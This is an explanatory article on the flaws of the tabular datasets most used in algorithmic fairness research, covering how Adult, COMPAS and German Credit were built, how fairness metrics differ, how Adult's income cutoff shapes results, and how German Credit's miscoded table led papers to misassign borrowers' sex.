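# Limitations of the standard tabular datasets in algorithmic fairness research: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and others

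## Which datasets does fairness research rely on, and why so few?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how automated decisions about people differ between groups and how to reduce those differences. Banks use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, and some American courts use them to help decide who is released before trial. These models learn from records of past cases. If the records reflect unequal treatment, or if a model learns one group's patterns better than another's, the decisions can disadvantage people by sex, race or age. Researchers have published several hundred methods for correcting this.

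Researchers need data about real people to show that a fairness method works, and they mostly use the same few datasets. Adult contains American incomes from 1994, COMPAS covers criminal defendants in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, and German Credit covers loans that a German bank made in the 1970s. These are the field's main benchmarks, meaning public datasets on which many papers test their methods so that readers can compare the results. Critics have documented faults in all three. How much those faults matter depends on how researchers use the data.

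### A fairness experiment from start to finish

Each row of the table is a person and each column a fact about that person, such as age, schooling or occupation. One column is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In Adult, the label is whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Another column holds a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which law or social norms bar discrimination. The researcher sets some rows aside (often a fifth), trains a model on the rest, and uses it to predict the labels of the rows set aside. The researcher then measures how often the predictions are right and how far they differ between groups. Next, the researcher adds a fairness intervention, a method that changes the data, the training or the model's outputs to reduce a measured gap between groups, and repeats the process, hoping for a much smaller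 gap with little loss of accuracy.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, tested a modified version of AdaBoost on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. AdaBoost, a standard method, adds up the votes of many very simple rules, training each new rule with extra weight on the people whom the earlier rules got wrong. In each round on Adult, the modified version finds the nearest set of weights that gives high-earning women and high-earning men almost the same total, and trains the next rule on those weights. The size of the rule's vote still comes from the original weights, which preserves AdaBoost's mathematical guarantees. Asiaee and Aryan state that the method doesn't directly constrain the final predictions, so they have to test whether the gap shrinks.

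On Adult, averaged over ten random splits, plain AdaBoost classified 85.4% of people correctly. The share of high earners it correctly identified differed between men and women by 18.5 percentage points. Reweighing, an older intervention that weights each combination of sex and income before training, cut that gap to 11.5 points and left accuracy almost unchanged at 85.3%. A strict setting of the new method cut the gap to 2.9 points but lowered accuracy to 80.4%.

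They also tried a rival method, exponentiated gradient, which reduced the gap to exactly zero in all ten splits with an accuracy of 76.1%. It almost certainly did so by making the same prediction for everyone. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone scores 76.1% and has no gap. On German Credit, the same method again had a zero gap and scored exactly 70.0%, which matches the share of good credits in that dataset (700 of 1,000 borrowers). A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the model's accuracy and the accuracy of a constant prediction.

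### What "gap" can mean

So far the gap has been a difference in one particular rate. Papers use several others, and they can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model predicts high income for 100 men and 100 women, with these (invented) results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners, predicted high (true positives) | 30 | 12 |
| High earners, predicted low (false negatives) | 10 | 8 |
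| Low earners, predicted high (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Low earners, predicted low (true negatives) | 50 | 76 |

Write $Y$ for the label, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group, with 1 as the positive value. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share given a positive prediction, whatever the true label:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{women})| = |40/100 - 16/100| = 0.24$$

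The equal opportunity gap looks only at people whose label really is positive, and compares the true positive rate, the share of them that the model finds:

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{women})| = |30/40 - 12/20| = 0.15$$

This is the quantity in Asiaee and Aryan's results above. Equalized odds is a stricter demand, since it also requires equal false positive rates, the share of people with a negative label whom the model wrongly marks positive. Here those are 10/60 for men and 4/80 for women, a difference of about 0.12. A common way to compute the equalized odds difference is to take the larger of the two gaps:

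$$\max(|\text{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women}}|,\ |\text{FPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}|) = \max(0.15,\ 0.12) = 0.15$$

Papers calculate and abbreviate these metrics differently, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the formula. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the two gaps, which would give 0.13 here. It also uses EOD for the equal opportunity gap, while *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) uses EOD for the equalized odds difference.

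The last measure, positive predictive value, turns the question round and asks what share of the positive predictions are correct:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1) = 30/40 \text{ for men}, \quad 12/16 \text{ for women}$$

Both come to 0.75. By this measure the model treats men and women identically, though it failed to do so on every other one. The cause is the base rate, the share of a group whose label is positive, which is 40% for the men and 20% for the women. Writing $p$ for the base rate and PPV for positive predictive value, simple algebra gives

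$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

Two groups with different base rates cannot have equal positive predictive values, true positive rates and false positive rates all at once, unless the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, with the COMPAS data in mind.

The word "positive" can also mislead. In Adult the positive label is a high income, which people want, but in COMPAS it is usually rearrest, which they want to avoid. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *It's COMPASlicated* that one of them had several times reviewed manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, just because the dataset codes high risk as positive.

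### The three tables

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) traces where the three most popular datasets came from. The table combines its findings with the row counts and attributes that papers commonly report.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | US Current Population Survey | Court, jail and prison records, Broward County, Florida | Loans by a regional bank in southern Germany |
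| Period | 1994 | 2013–14 | 1973–75 |
| Rows | 48,842 | 7,214 before filtering | 1,000 |
| Label | Income above $50,000 | Rearrest within two years | Good or bad credit |
| Protected attributes in use | Sex, race | Race, sex, age | Age, sex |

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from the census files to test learning algorithms in general. In 1996 they gave it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of practice data. German Credit is in the same archive and came from a study of computer-assisted lending.

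COMPAS is the only one of these datasets that began as an inquiry into bias. It is named after a commercial score, made by Northpointe, that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, matched them with criminal records, and reported that the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest in either group. ProPublica was comparing error rates and Northpointe was comparing predictive values, so the formula above explains how both could be right. In fairness papers, "COMPAS" nearly always means ProPublica's table, which researchers use to train and test their own models, not to test Northpointe's score.

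Even these basic facts vary from paper to paper. *Fairway* (2020) lists COMPAS with 7,214 rows. Li and colleagues use 6,172, and Asiaee and Aryan, who keep only Black and white defendants, use 5,278. For German Credit, papers define the protected group differently. *CAFP* (2026) divides borrowers at age 25, while *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) separates those aged 25 to 60 from everyone younger or older. Asiaee and Aryan use sex, which the file does not reliably record.

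### How concentrated the field is

Fabris and colleagues searched seven major conferences and a set of specialist workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for papers with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title, and discarded by hand the ones that used those words in another sense. The remaining 558 articles used 226 datasets. More than 100 of these datasets appeared in only one article, and only nine appeared in ten or more. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35, and Communities and Crime, a table of crime rates in American communities, in 26.

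The 118 articles that used Adult are about a fifth of those surveyed, but that share understates how common Adult is in the kind of experiment described here, because the survey also covered work on images, language and pure theory. Hort and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted only papers about fairness interventions and found 324 with experiments. Of these, 77% used Adult, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit. At least 91 papers must have used both Adult and COMPAS, since their shares add up to 128%. Papers most often used two datasets, the average was 2.7, and nine in ten used four or fewer.

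*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), a newer survey from software engineering, includes 95 studies from a search updated in September 2025. Of these, 48 used Adult, 37 used German Credit and 30 used COMPAS. These surveys cover different literatures, so comparing them cannot establish a trend, but the same three datasets are the most used in each.

### How it came about

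Researchers who began studying discrimination in data mining around 2008 needed tables that recorded sex, age or race alongside an outcome that mattered, and the UCI archive already held two. A founding paper by Dino Pedreschi and colleagues (2008) used German Credit, and one by Toon Calders and colleagues (2009) used Adult. ProPublica released the COMPAS data in 2016 with a famous news story. Only three years later, Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), thought it had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field, though later counts put Adult ahead.

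Fabris and colleagues think this early fame probably explains most of the datasets' continued popularity, but they also see some good reasons for it. The three tables record real human processes, contain protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups, which gives researchers a gap to work on. Readers can also see that nobody made up a familiar table to suit the method.

Software then made the familiar datasets easy to use. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy et al., 2018) presented a free IBM package of fairness measures and interventions that could load seven datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing records, and three versions of a US survey of medical spending. The package provides cleaned data with the groups already defined. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* takes all four of its datasets from the package and gives reproducibility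 as the reason, which is fair. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) takes five and notes that this number compares favourably with the rest of the literature.

The four most used datasets in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's count are also the first four in the package's list. The package's developers chose datasets that were already popular, and the package presumably influenced which datasets researchers used in turn. Other packages also offer few datasets. Simson and colleagues count six in Fairlearn, eight in a more recent version of AI Fairness 360, and eleven in Aequitas Flow.

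Bao and colleagues put much of the blame on publishing practices in computer science. In a paper about a new method, the data serves to compare it with other methods, and few readers ask what can be learned from the data about courts or banks. When an influential paper uses a dataset, follow-up papers repeat the experiment, and reviewers soon expect to see it, which makes leaving it out "a dangerous gamble". If a conference reviewer asks for one more experiment, researchers may have less than a week to reply. They can get a free table with a column for race in that time, but access to other criminal justice data can take months of applications.

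This account comes from people who know the system from inside, but they offer no survey of reviewers to back it. Other papers give it some support. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* summarizes the criticisms of Adult and COMPAS, and in the same passage advises using at least those two so that results are easy to compare with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) is a starker example. It sets out Bao and colleagues' objections to COMPAS, accepts them, and reports results on COMPAS anyway, because the method it improves on had been demonstrated on that dataset. Each such decision is reasonable for the person making it, and each gives the next author another result on the same datasets to compare against.

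### The habit in 2025 and 2026

The old datasets are still the default, even though criticism of them has been in print for years and larger, newer ones now exist. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, December 2025) uses Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and the medical spending survey to test a scheme for weighing eight measures of fairness against each other. *CAFP* (April 2026) uses only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

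Fairness research that uses large language models can still rely on the same datasets. Li and colleagues used Adult, COMPAS and a table of Taiwanese credit card customers to compare eight older interventions with eight that rely on a large language model. In the language model methods, the researcher turns each row of the table into a description in words and asks the model for a prediction. The older methods did better on both fairness and accuracy. Earlier studies had favoured the language models largely because they used artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. Switching to such samples improved the language models' fairness scores by 36% to 138%.

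*FairSplit* (October 2026) presents a method that works on a model's internal representation of its inputs. The paper tests the method on three collections of face photographs, using large pretrained vision models for some of them, and on two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS.

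## What is wrong with the Adult income data?

Adult's documentation omits the exact census product the data came from and people's incomes in dollars. In the dataset's UCI Machine Learning Repository entry, *Adult* (1996), Kohavi and Becker gave the source as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several US Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues identified the product and rebuilt the table from it with incomes in dollars. This let them move the $50,000 cutoff, and they found that many fairness results changed when they did.

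### Tracing the data to its source

Kohavi also co-created KDD Census-Income, a larger relative of Adult. Its documentation led Ding and colleagues to the 1994 edition of an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment figures. They obtained the survey through IPUMS, an archive of census records.

Adult has 15 columns, including the label, and its documentation does not identify the survey variables they came from. The supplement has more than 400 candidates. Working one column at a time, Ding and colleagues searched the archive for plausible variables, wrote out by hand how each variable's codes would translate into Adult's, and looked for every row of Adult among the survey records. They accepted a variable only if each of the 48,842 rows had a survey record with the same values in that column and in every column already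 matched. This test is demanding because a wrong variable would have to match by chance for tens of thousands of people.

Thirteen of the 15 columns matched and native country nearly did, so the identification looks secure. Ding and colleagues had to recode Russia and Guyana as "unknown" to match native country in every row, and they don't know why. They found no match for the last column, a survey weight named "fnlwgt". Kohavi and Becker had kept people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a weight above 1. Without the weight, Ding and colleagues could apply only the first three rules, which probably explains why they got 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult.

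### What the $50,000 cutoff does to accuracy

The median income in 1994 was $26,000, well below the $50,000 threshold. Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that always predicts a low income is therefore right about 76% of the time overall, 88% of the time for Black people and 89% for women.

Ding and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on the original Adult data. The table compares its accuracy with that of the constant prediction. The figures for men are approximate because they are calculated from those for women and for everyone.

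| | Always predicting "low" | Logistic regression | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 | 38% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 | 28% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 | 34% |
| Men | 69.6% | about 81.2% | about 11.6 | about 38% |

Machine learning models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, but here the model seems to do better on them, mostly because of the base rates. The constant prediction is 19 points more accurate for women than for men, and the logistic regression narrows that lead to 11 or 12 points. The logistic regression improves least on the constant prediction for Black people, removing only 28% of the errors.

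Models trained on Adult are more accurate for women and Black people than for men and white people, but their true positive rates are lower for women and Black people. A researcher who compared only accuracy would therefore conclude that the models favour these groups. On the reconstructed data, a stronger model with 86.4% accuracy correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners.

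The percentiles are consistent with the dataset's own base rates, with one discrepancy in the literature. According to the notes Kohavi and Becker filed with the data at UCI, 76.07% of people had incomes of $50,000 or less. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) finds that 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men had incomes above that, so always predicting $50,000 or less is right for 89.1% of women. Cleaning changes these shares very little. They are 11.2% and 30.9% in the version used by *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), which has about 2,400 fewer rows.

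For Black people, however, Fabris and colleagues state in a preprint of their survey that the constant prediction is right 93% of the time, which is probably a mistake. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that just under 13% of Black people, Native Americans and people of "other" race earn more than $50,000, which fits an accuracy of 88% much better. The figure for all non-white people, 15.3%, also supports 88%, because if only 7% of Black people were above the cutoff, more than 40% of Asians and Pacific Islanders would have to be, compared with 25.4% of white people.

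The high cutoff also makes it hard to distinguish models by accuracy. Kohavi and Becker's 1996 notes already list an accuracy of 85.9% for one method, after removing incomplete rows, and 80.5% for a rule that uses a single column.

### What happens when the cutoff moves

Ding and colleagues made a version of the dataset for each of a series of income cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000. On each version, they trained gradient boosted decision trees, a model that adds up small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the previous ones. They recorded the model's accuracy and its demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps between men and women.

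They then applied three fairness interventions to the same kind of model, one for each stage at which a researcher can step in:

- *Learning fair representations* re-encodes the data before training, keeping as much information as it can while evening out the predictions for the two groups.
- *Exponentiated gradient*, the method that reached a zero gap in Asiaee and Aryan's tests, builds the fairness condition into the training.
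- *Post-processing* leaves the trained model alone and adjusts the bar for a positive prediction separately for men and women.

In the main experiment, all three methods were set to satisfy demographic parity. In a second experiment, exponentiated gradient and post-processing were set to satisfy equal opportunity, and the results were very similar.

The first finding is that the model lost significantly more accuracy in reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity with an income cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Arithmetic suggests why, at least for demographic parity. A model that predicted every label in Adult correctly would give a positive prediction to 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women. Since women are only a third of the dataset, the way to close the gap with the fewest errors is to raise the women's rate to 30.4%, which means a wrong prediction for 19.5% of women, or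 about 6.5% of everyone. This loss of accuracy is proportional to the difference between the base rates. Men and women would hardly differ at a cutoff of zero or a million dollars, so the difference must peak somewhere in between, presumably closer to the median income than $50,000 is.

The second finding is that the trade-off between fairness criteria also depends on the income cutoff. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cutoff rose. If the imaginary perfect model has to select 24% of each group, it can find every high-earning woman but at most 79% of the high-earning men, because 30.4% of men are high earners. As the cutoff rises, the ratio between the two groups' base rates tends to grow, so selecting the same share of each group produces a larger gap in true positive rates. A paper that reports how two criteria conflict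 on Adult has therefore measured that conflict at only one cutoff.

Third, Ding and colleagues found it hard to compare methods at high income cutoffs, because so few people have a positive label that the confidence intervals around the equal opportunity gap become very wide. Even at the $50,000 cutoff, their test set of 13,755 people would include only about 500 high-earning women, so an estimate of the true positive rate for women would be uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

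Ding and colleagues chose the settings for the "learning fair representations" method by searching for the best result at $50,000, so some of its trouble at other cutoffs may come from the tuning. They also tuned the base model at that cutoff. Tuning is less of a concern for exponentiated gradient, which ran on its default settings. The experiment covers one type of model and one protected attribute. The training and test sets total 45,849 people, and Ding and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 3,682. These limits don't undermine the main finding, that a researcher can change how much accuracy appears to be lost by making a model fairer just by moving an income cutoff that Kohavi and Becker picked for other reasons. The many papers that used $50,000 probably found a smaller loss than they would have at a more ordinary income.

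Some researchers have adjusted the data or labels they use. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), a study of how anonymizing data affects fairness, uses the reconstructed version of Adult, sets the income cutoff at the median by default, and repeats part of the analysis at other values. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses the median, $38,000, as the cutoff for a newer census dataset but also includes the old UCI version of Adult. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (November 2026) combines Adult's income label with education to create the three-valued label it required.

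### What the label measures

Kohavi and Becker made Adult's label by splitting a field called "agrossincome", meaning adjusted gross income, according to their notes, which are more specific about the label than most papers are. The label in KDD Census-Income uses total personal income instead, and that dataset's documentation warns that it "may, therefore, behave differently" (quoted in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

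Adjusted gross income is a person's income from taxable sources, minus items such as alimony and contributions to a retirement account. The interviewers never asked for it. According to IPUMS, the Census Bureau estimated it with a model that simulates tax returns, partly from outside sources such as tax statistics. The same model produced the survey's figures for capital gains and capital losses, which are both columns in Adult. A classifier trained on Adult therefore learns, to some extent, to predict one output of the tax model from two others.

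A bigger problem may be that the label of a married person who filed jointly describes the couple. According to IPUMS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for this variable in the survey files from 1992 to 2010, the value comes from the head of the tax filing unit. A married couple who file a joint return are one unit. The entry doesn't specify what the file contains for the other spouse. If it repeats the couple's figure, a wife's label depends on her husband's earnings as well as her own. If it contains a zero, Kohavi and Becker's rule, which kept only incomes above $100, removed that spouse from the dataset.

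This is an inference from the documentation. Ding and colleagues do not discuss it and write of individual income throughout. But the second possibility would explain why Adult is 66.9% male when women made up nearly half of American workers in the mid-1990s. If many working wives are missing, and the remaining husbands are recorded with the couple's combined income, then part of the gap between 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, which fairness papers treat as a difference between the sexes, is a gap between couples and single women.

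People also tend to under-report their income in household surveys, a problem the Census Bureau recognized at the time. Under-reporting moves some people from just above the cutoff to just below it. This matters for a fairness result mainly if one group under-reports more than another, which researchers can't check using Adult.

Even with perfect labels, the prediction task would have little apparent practical use. Fabris and colleagues call it contrived, and it is hard to think of an institution that needs to guess from someone's occupation and marital status whether they earn more than $50,000. Researchers who want to study a realistic decision have to use income as a stand-in for one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, which is about software that screens job applicants, treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant to the next stage.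 But a high income is at best an indirect result of many hiring decisions, made by many employers over a career.

### A good survey, then a rough filter

The survey itself is better than most sources of machine learning data. Fabris and colleagues describe how the Census Bureau divided the country into strata, chose a county or group of counties from each, and then sampled addresses within them, reaching over 70,000 households. Trained, paid interviewers questioned people at home or by telephone. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew they were part of a statistical sample. The Bureau documented its variables in detail, which is why Ding and colleagues could reconstruct the dataset 27 years later. They contrast this with machine learning datasets collected haphazardly, without consent, or with poorly paid labour.

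Adult keeps only part of this advantage, because Kohavi and Becker then filtered the sample. They wanted "reasonably clean records" for testing algorithms, and nothing suggests they meant to estimate anything about the population. Their rules excluded everyone without paid work or with a very low or negative income. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), a paper about making such choices visible, tests similar rules on newer census data. It also tries dropping the income and hours rules, on the grounds that people who did not work or who lost money are still valid cases for the prediction. Results on Adult apply at most to people with jobs, and they don't fully represent that group if the tax variable did remove working wives.

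### Faults in individual columns

**Missing values.** Le Quy and colleagues count 3,620 rows, or 7.4%, with at least one missing value. Most of the gaps are in occupation (2,809) and type of employer (2,799), and another 857 are in native country. Many researchers delete these rows, others keep them, and some papers don't report which they did. According to Kohavi and Becker's notes, deleting them raises the share of high earners from 23.93% to 24.78%, which implies that only about 13% of the people in those rows were high earners. The gaps are also easy to miss because the file marks them with a question mark. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that common software will treat the question mark as another occupation unless the user specifies otherwise.

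The Census Bureau capped the capital gains column at $99,999 to make rich respondents harder to identify. The cap probably does little harm to the prediction task, since anyone with a gain that large would normally have an income above $50,000. The column is zero in 44,807 of the 48,842 rows.

The column "fnlwgt" holds a survey weight. The name is short for "final weight" but can be mistaken for a wage, and the column contains the largest numbers in the table. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes it as the number of Americans the respondent represents and reports a correlation with the label of only −0.01. Fabris and colleagues consider its precise definition unknown, and Ding and colleagues could not match it to any weight in the survey. Researchers agree that it is not a fact about the person and makes little sense as an input to a model. Le Quy and colleagues discard it, but *Be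 Intentional About Fairness!* keeps it, split at the median.

Fairness is another reason to discard the weight. The Census Bureau adjusted its weights to match population totals by race, age and sex, and by Hispanic origin, so a researcher who deletes the race and sex columns but keeps the weight may leave a little information about both in the data. The weight is only weakly correlated with income, so the effect on published results is probably small.

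**Race.** The column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. The last three together make up less than 5% of the rows, and Asian-Pac-Islander is an outdated category that combines two populations. Many papers reduce the column to white and non-white, which groups Black people, about 12% of whom are above the cutoff, with Asians and Pacific Islanders, for whom the figures above imply a rate of more than 25%. The column has no value for Hispanic people, and Adult has no other column for ethnicity, although the Census Bureau had added 2,500 housing units to the March 1994 survey to get more reliable information about Hispanic people.

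## What is wrong with the German Credit data?

German Credit's documentation was wrong, not just incomplete like Adult's. The file stores most facts about borrowers as short codes, and the code table that came with it defined many of these codes incorrectly. One of these errors led researchers to believe wrongly that the file records each borrower's sex.

The German Credit data describes 1,000 loans from a bank that Fabris and colleagues think was most likely Hypo Bank. Walter Häußler, who worked at Hypo Bank, used the data in a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. Each row has 20 facts about the borrower and the loan. The label is "good" for the 700 people who paid every instalment on time and "bad" for the other 300, whose problems ranged from late payment to default. The data reached the UCI archive in 1994 through Statlog, a European research project, and most fairness papers use this release.

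### How the codes went wrong

The statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected the table in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*. Grömping used a copy of the data from an archive at LMU Munich, along with other German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the corrected data separately as *South German Credit* (2019), with a warning about "severe errors in the coding information" in the old release.

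The Munich archive's code table, reproduced in the Universität Hamburg statistics handout *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, suggests how the mistake happened. For each column, the table lists the categories and, next to each one, a score based on the judgment of experienced loan officers. The data file contains these scores, but whoever wrote the Statlog table seems to have ignored them and numbered the categories in the order listed.

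The German list gives the checking account categories as overdrawn (score 2), under 200 marks (3), 200 marks or more (4) and no account (1). The Statlog table, still available as WU Vienna's *German Credit data*, has the same four categories in the same order but numbers them 1 to 4. The same mistake, numbering categories by position instead of score, would explain the errors in credit history, loan purpose, savings, property, housing, and marital status and sex. Columns whose scores followed the order of the list, such as length of employment, were unaffected.

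The table below shows some of the changes. The counts and the shares of bad loans are calculated from the percentages in the Hamburg handout.

| Column and code | Borrowers | Meaning in Statlog | Corrected meaning | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 1 | 274 | Overdrawn | No account | 49% |
| Checking account, 4 | 394 | No account | 200 marks or more, or salary paid in | 12% |
| Credit history, 0 | 40 | No earlier credits, or all repaid on time | Late payments in the past | 63% |
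| Credit history, 4 | 293 | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | Repaid all credits at this bank on time | 17% |
| Purpose, 3 | 280 | Radio or television | Furniture or equipment | 22% |
| Housing, 2 | about 714 | Owns | Rents | 26% |
| Marital status and sex, 4 | 92 | Married or widowed man | Single woman | 27% |

Under the old table, people with no checking account looked like the safest customers, and a "critical account" looked like a better sign than a clean record. The corrected meanings are much easier to believe for these two columns, but not for every column. In the corrected version, 44% of people with real estate have bad loans, against 21% of people with no known property. The case for the correction has to rest on the German documents, because plausibility would sometimes favour the old table.

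The two tables differ on seven of the 13 columns that Statlog treats as categories. Four of Statlog's seven "numerical" columns contain codes for ranges. A 2 for the number of loans at the bank means two or three, and a 4 for the instalment rate means less than 20% of disposable income. The instalment codes are also in reverse order, so a higher code means a lighter burden.

The "foreign worker" column has a different fault. In both tables, 1 means yes and 2 means no, but the values in the file were reversed. Taken literally, the Statlog release describes 963 foreign workers and 37 Germans, an unlikely mix for a regional bank in southern Germany. Raco, in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, reproduces code, based on Grömping's report, that swaps the two values in this column and in the column on dependants.

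### Why the file cannot show a borrower's sex

One column combines sex with marital status. The Statlog table lists five values for it, including 2 for women who are divorced, separated or married and 5 for single women. No row has the value 5, and this apparent absence of single women might have been a reason to doubt the table. A researcher who trusts the table will count the 310 people with a 2 as women and the other 690 as men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) does this, and reports 109 bad loans among the women and 191 among the men.

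The German table gives the same code, 2, to single men and to women who are or were married. The file contains only the code, and no other column separates the two groups. The column does reveal the sex of the other 690 people. Of these, 598 are men who are or were married and 92 are single women. The Statlog table describes these women as married or widowed men. The German table doesn't list widowed women, so nobody knows which code they have.

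The Hamburg handout still gives separate percentages for the two groups combined under the value 2. These work out to 204 single men, 75 of them with bad loans, and 106 women, 34 of them with bad loans. The totals exactly match the 310 people and 109 bad loans in the file. The supposed sexes can therefore be compared with the real ones in total, though not person by person.

| | Borrowers | Bad loans | Share bad |
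|---|---|---|---|
| "Women" under the Statlog table | 310 | 109 | 35.2% |
| "Men" under the Statlog table | 690 | 191 | 27.7% |
| Actual women | 198 | 59 | 29.8% |
| Actual men | 802 | 241 | 30.0% |

About two-thirds of the people whom fairness papers call women in the German Credit data were men, and the usual method of assigning sex gets 296 borrowers wrong. Many papers try to correct for a gap of 7.5 percentage points in bad-loan rates between the supposed sexes, but this gap disappears with the correct totals. It mostly reflects marital status. About 37% of single men had bad loans, compared with 27% of married or widowed men.

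The mix-up would also hide most of a real difference between women and men. Suppose the two sexes differ by an amount $d$ on some measure, whatever their marital status. The groups in the Statlog release would then differ by only

$$\left(\frac{106}{310} - \frac{92}{690}\right) d \approx 0.21\,d$$

A true difference of 10 percentage points would look like 2. Dropping the 310 people whose sex is unclear from the data doesn't help, because the remaining men are or were married and the remaining women are single. Any difference between those groups could be due to sex or to marital status.

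### Papers that use sex anyway

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 publications using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender from it. The publications they reviewed run only to 2021, so some may have been written before Grömping's correction. Later authors had less excuse, but they also had misleading guides, such as the 2021 survey of fairness datasets by Le Quy and colleagues, which splits the column into "sex" and "marital status" as a routine step.

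At least eight papers from 2026 still use sex or gender as a protected attribute on German Credit, including Asiaee and Aryan, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). In September, *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks, reported discrimination in all 200 of its German Credit test cases, with age and sex as the protected attributes.

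*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) follows earlier work in counting "male single" and "male divorced/separated" as men and the matching female categories as women, but it doesn't mention "male married/widowed". If the researchers dropped the 92 rows with that label, they removed the only borrowers in the file who are known to be women.

Some papers also draw conclusions about lending. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) finds that loan duration and amount are fair and useful for prediction on German Credit, with gender as the protected attribute. It suggests that financial attributes in credit decisions are more evenly spread across groups than the factors behind income in Adult. But almost any attribute would look evenly spread across groups as mixed as these.

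Age is a safer protected attribute, because its column is the same in both releases. *findr* (2026), a paper on transparent credit models, uses the corrected data and compares the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under with everyone else. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), from November, also uses age but still relies on the Statlog release.

### When a wrong code changes the numbers

Most of the errors make no difference to an ordinary model. The usual approach turns each category into its own yes-or-no column, and the model learns that people with code 4 tend to repay, whatever code 4 means. Accuracy and fairness gaps would be identical under either table. Fabris and colleagues therefore consider the errors harmless when the aim is only to test a method, except in work that explains a model's decisions or explores the data.

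The results change when a researcher uses the codes' supposed meanings to construct variables. The main example is extracting sex, which determines who belongs to which group, but merging or ordering categories by their supposed meanings also changes the results. A fairness intervention can still shrink the gap between people with code 2 and everyone else, which shows how the algorithm behaves but isn't evidence about women and men.

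With the foreign worker column, the size of the gap is right but its direction is wrong. Only 4 of the 37 actual foreign workers had bad loans, or 11%, compared with 31% of the Germans. Anyone using the Statlog table would see foreign workers as the riskier group. (With 37 people, of course, neither figure says much.)

The wrong meanings do more harm when the data is given to language models, because these models use the words that describe each value. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) turned each row into phrases and asked models to classify the borrower, in some runs without any solved examples. If the phrases came from the Statlog table, a prompt would describe a borrower who had repaid every loan at the bank as having a critical account. In the runs without examples, the models had only the descriptions to base their classifications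 on.

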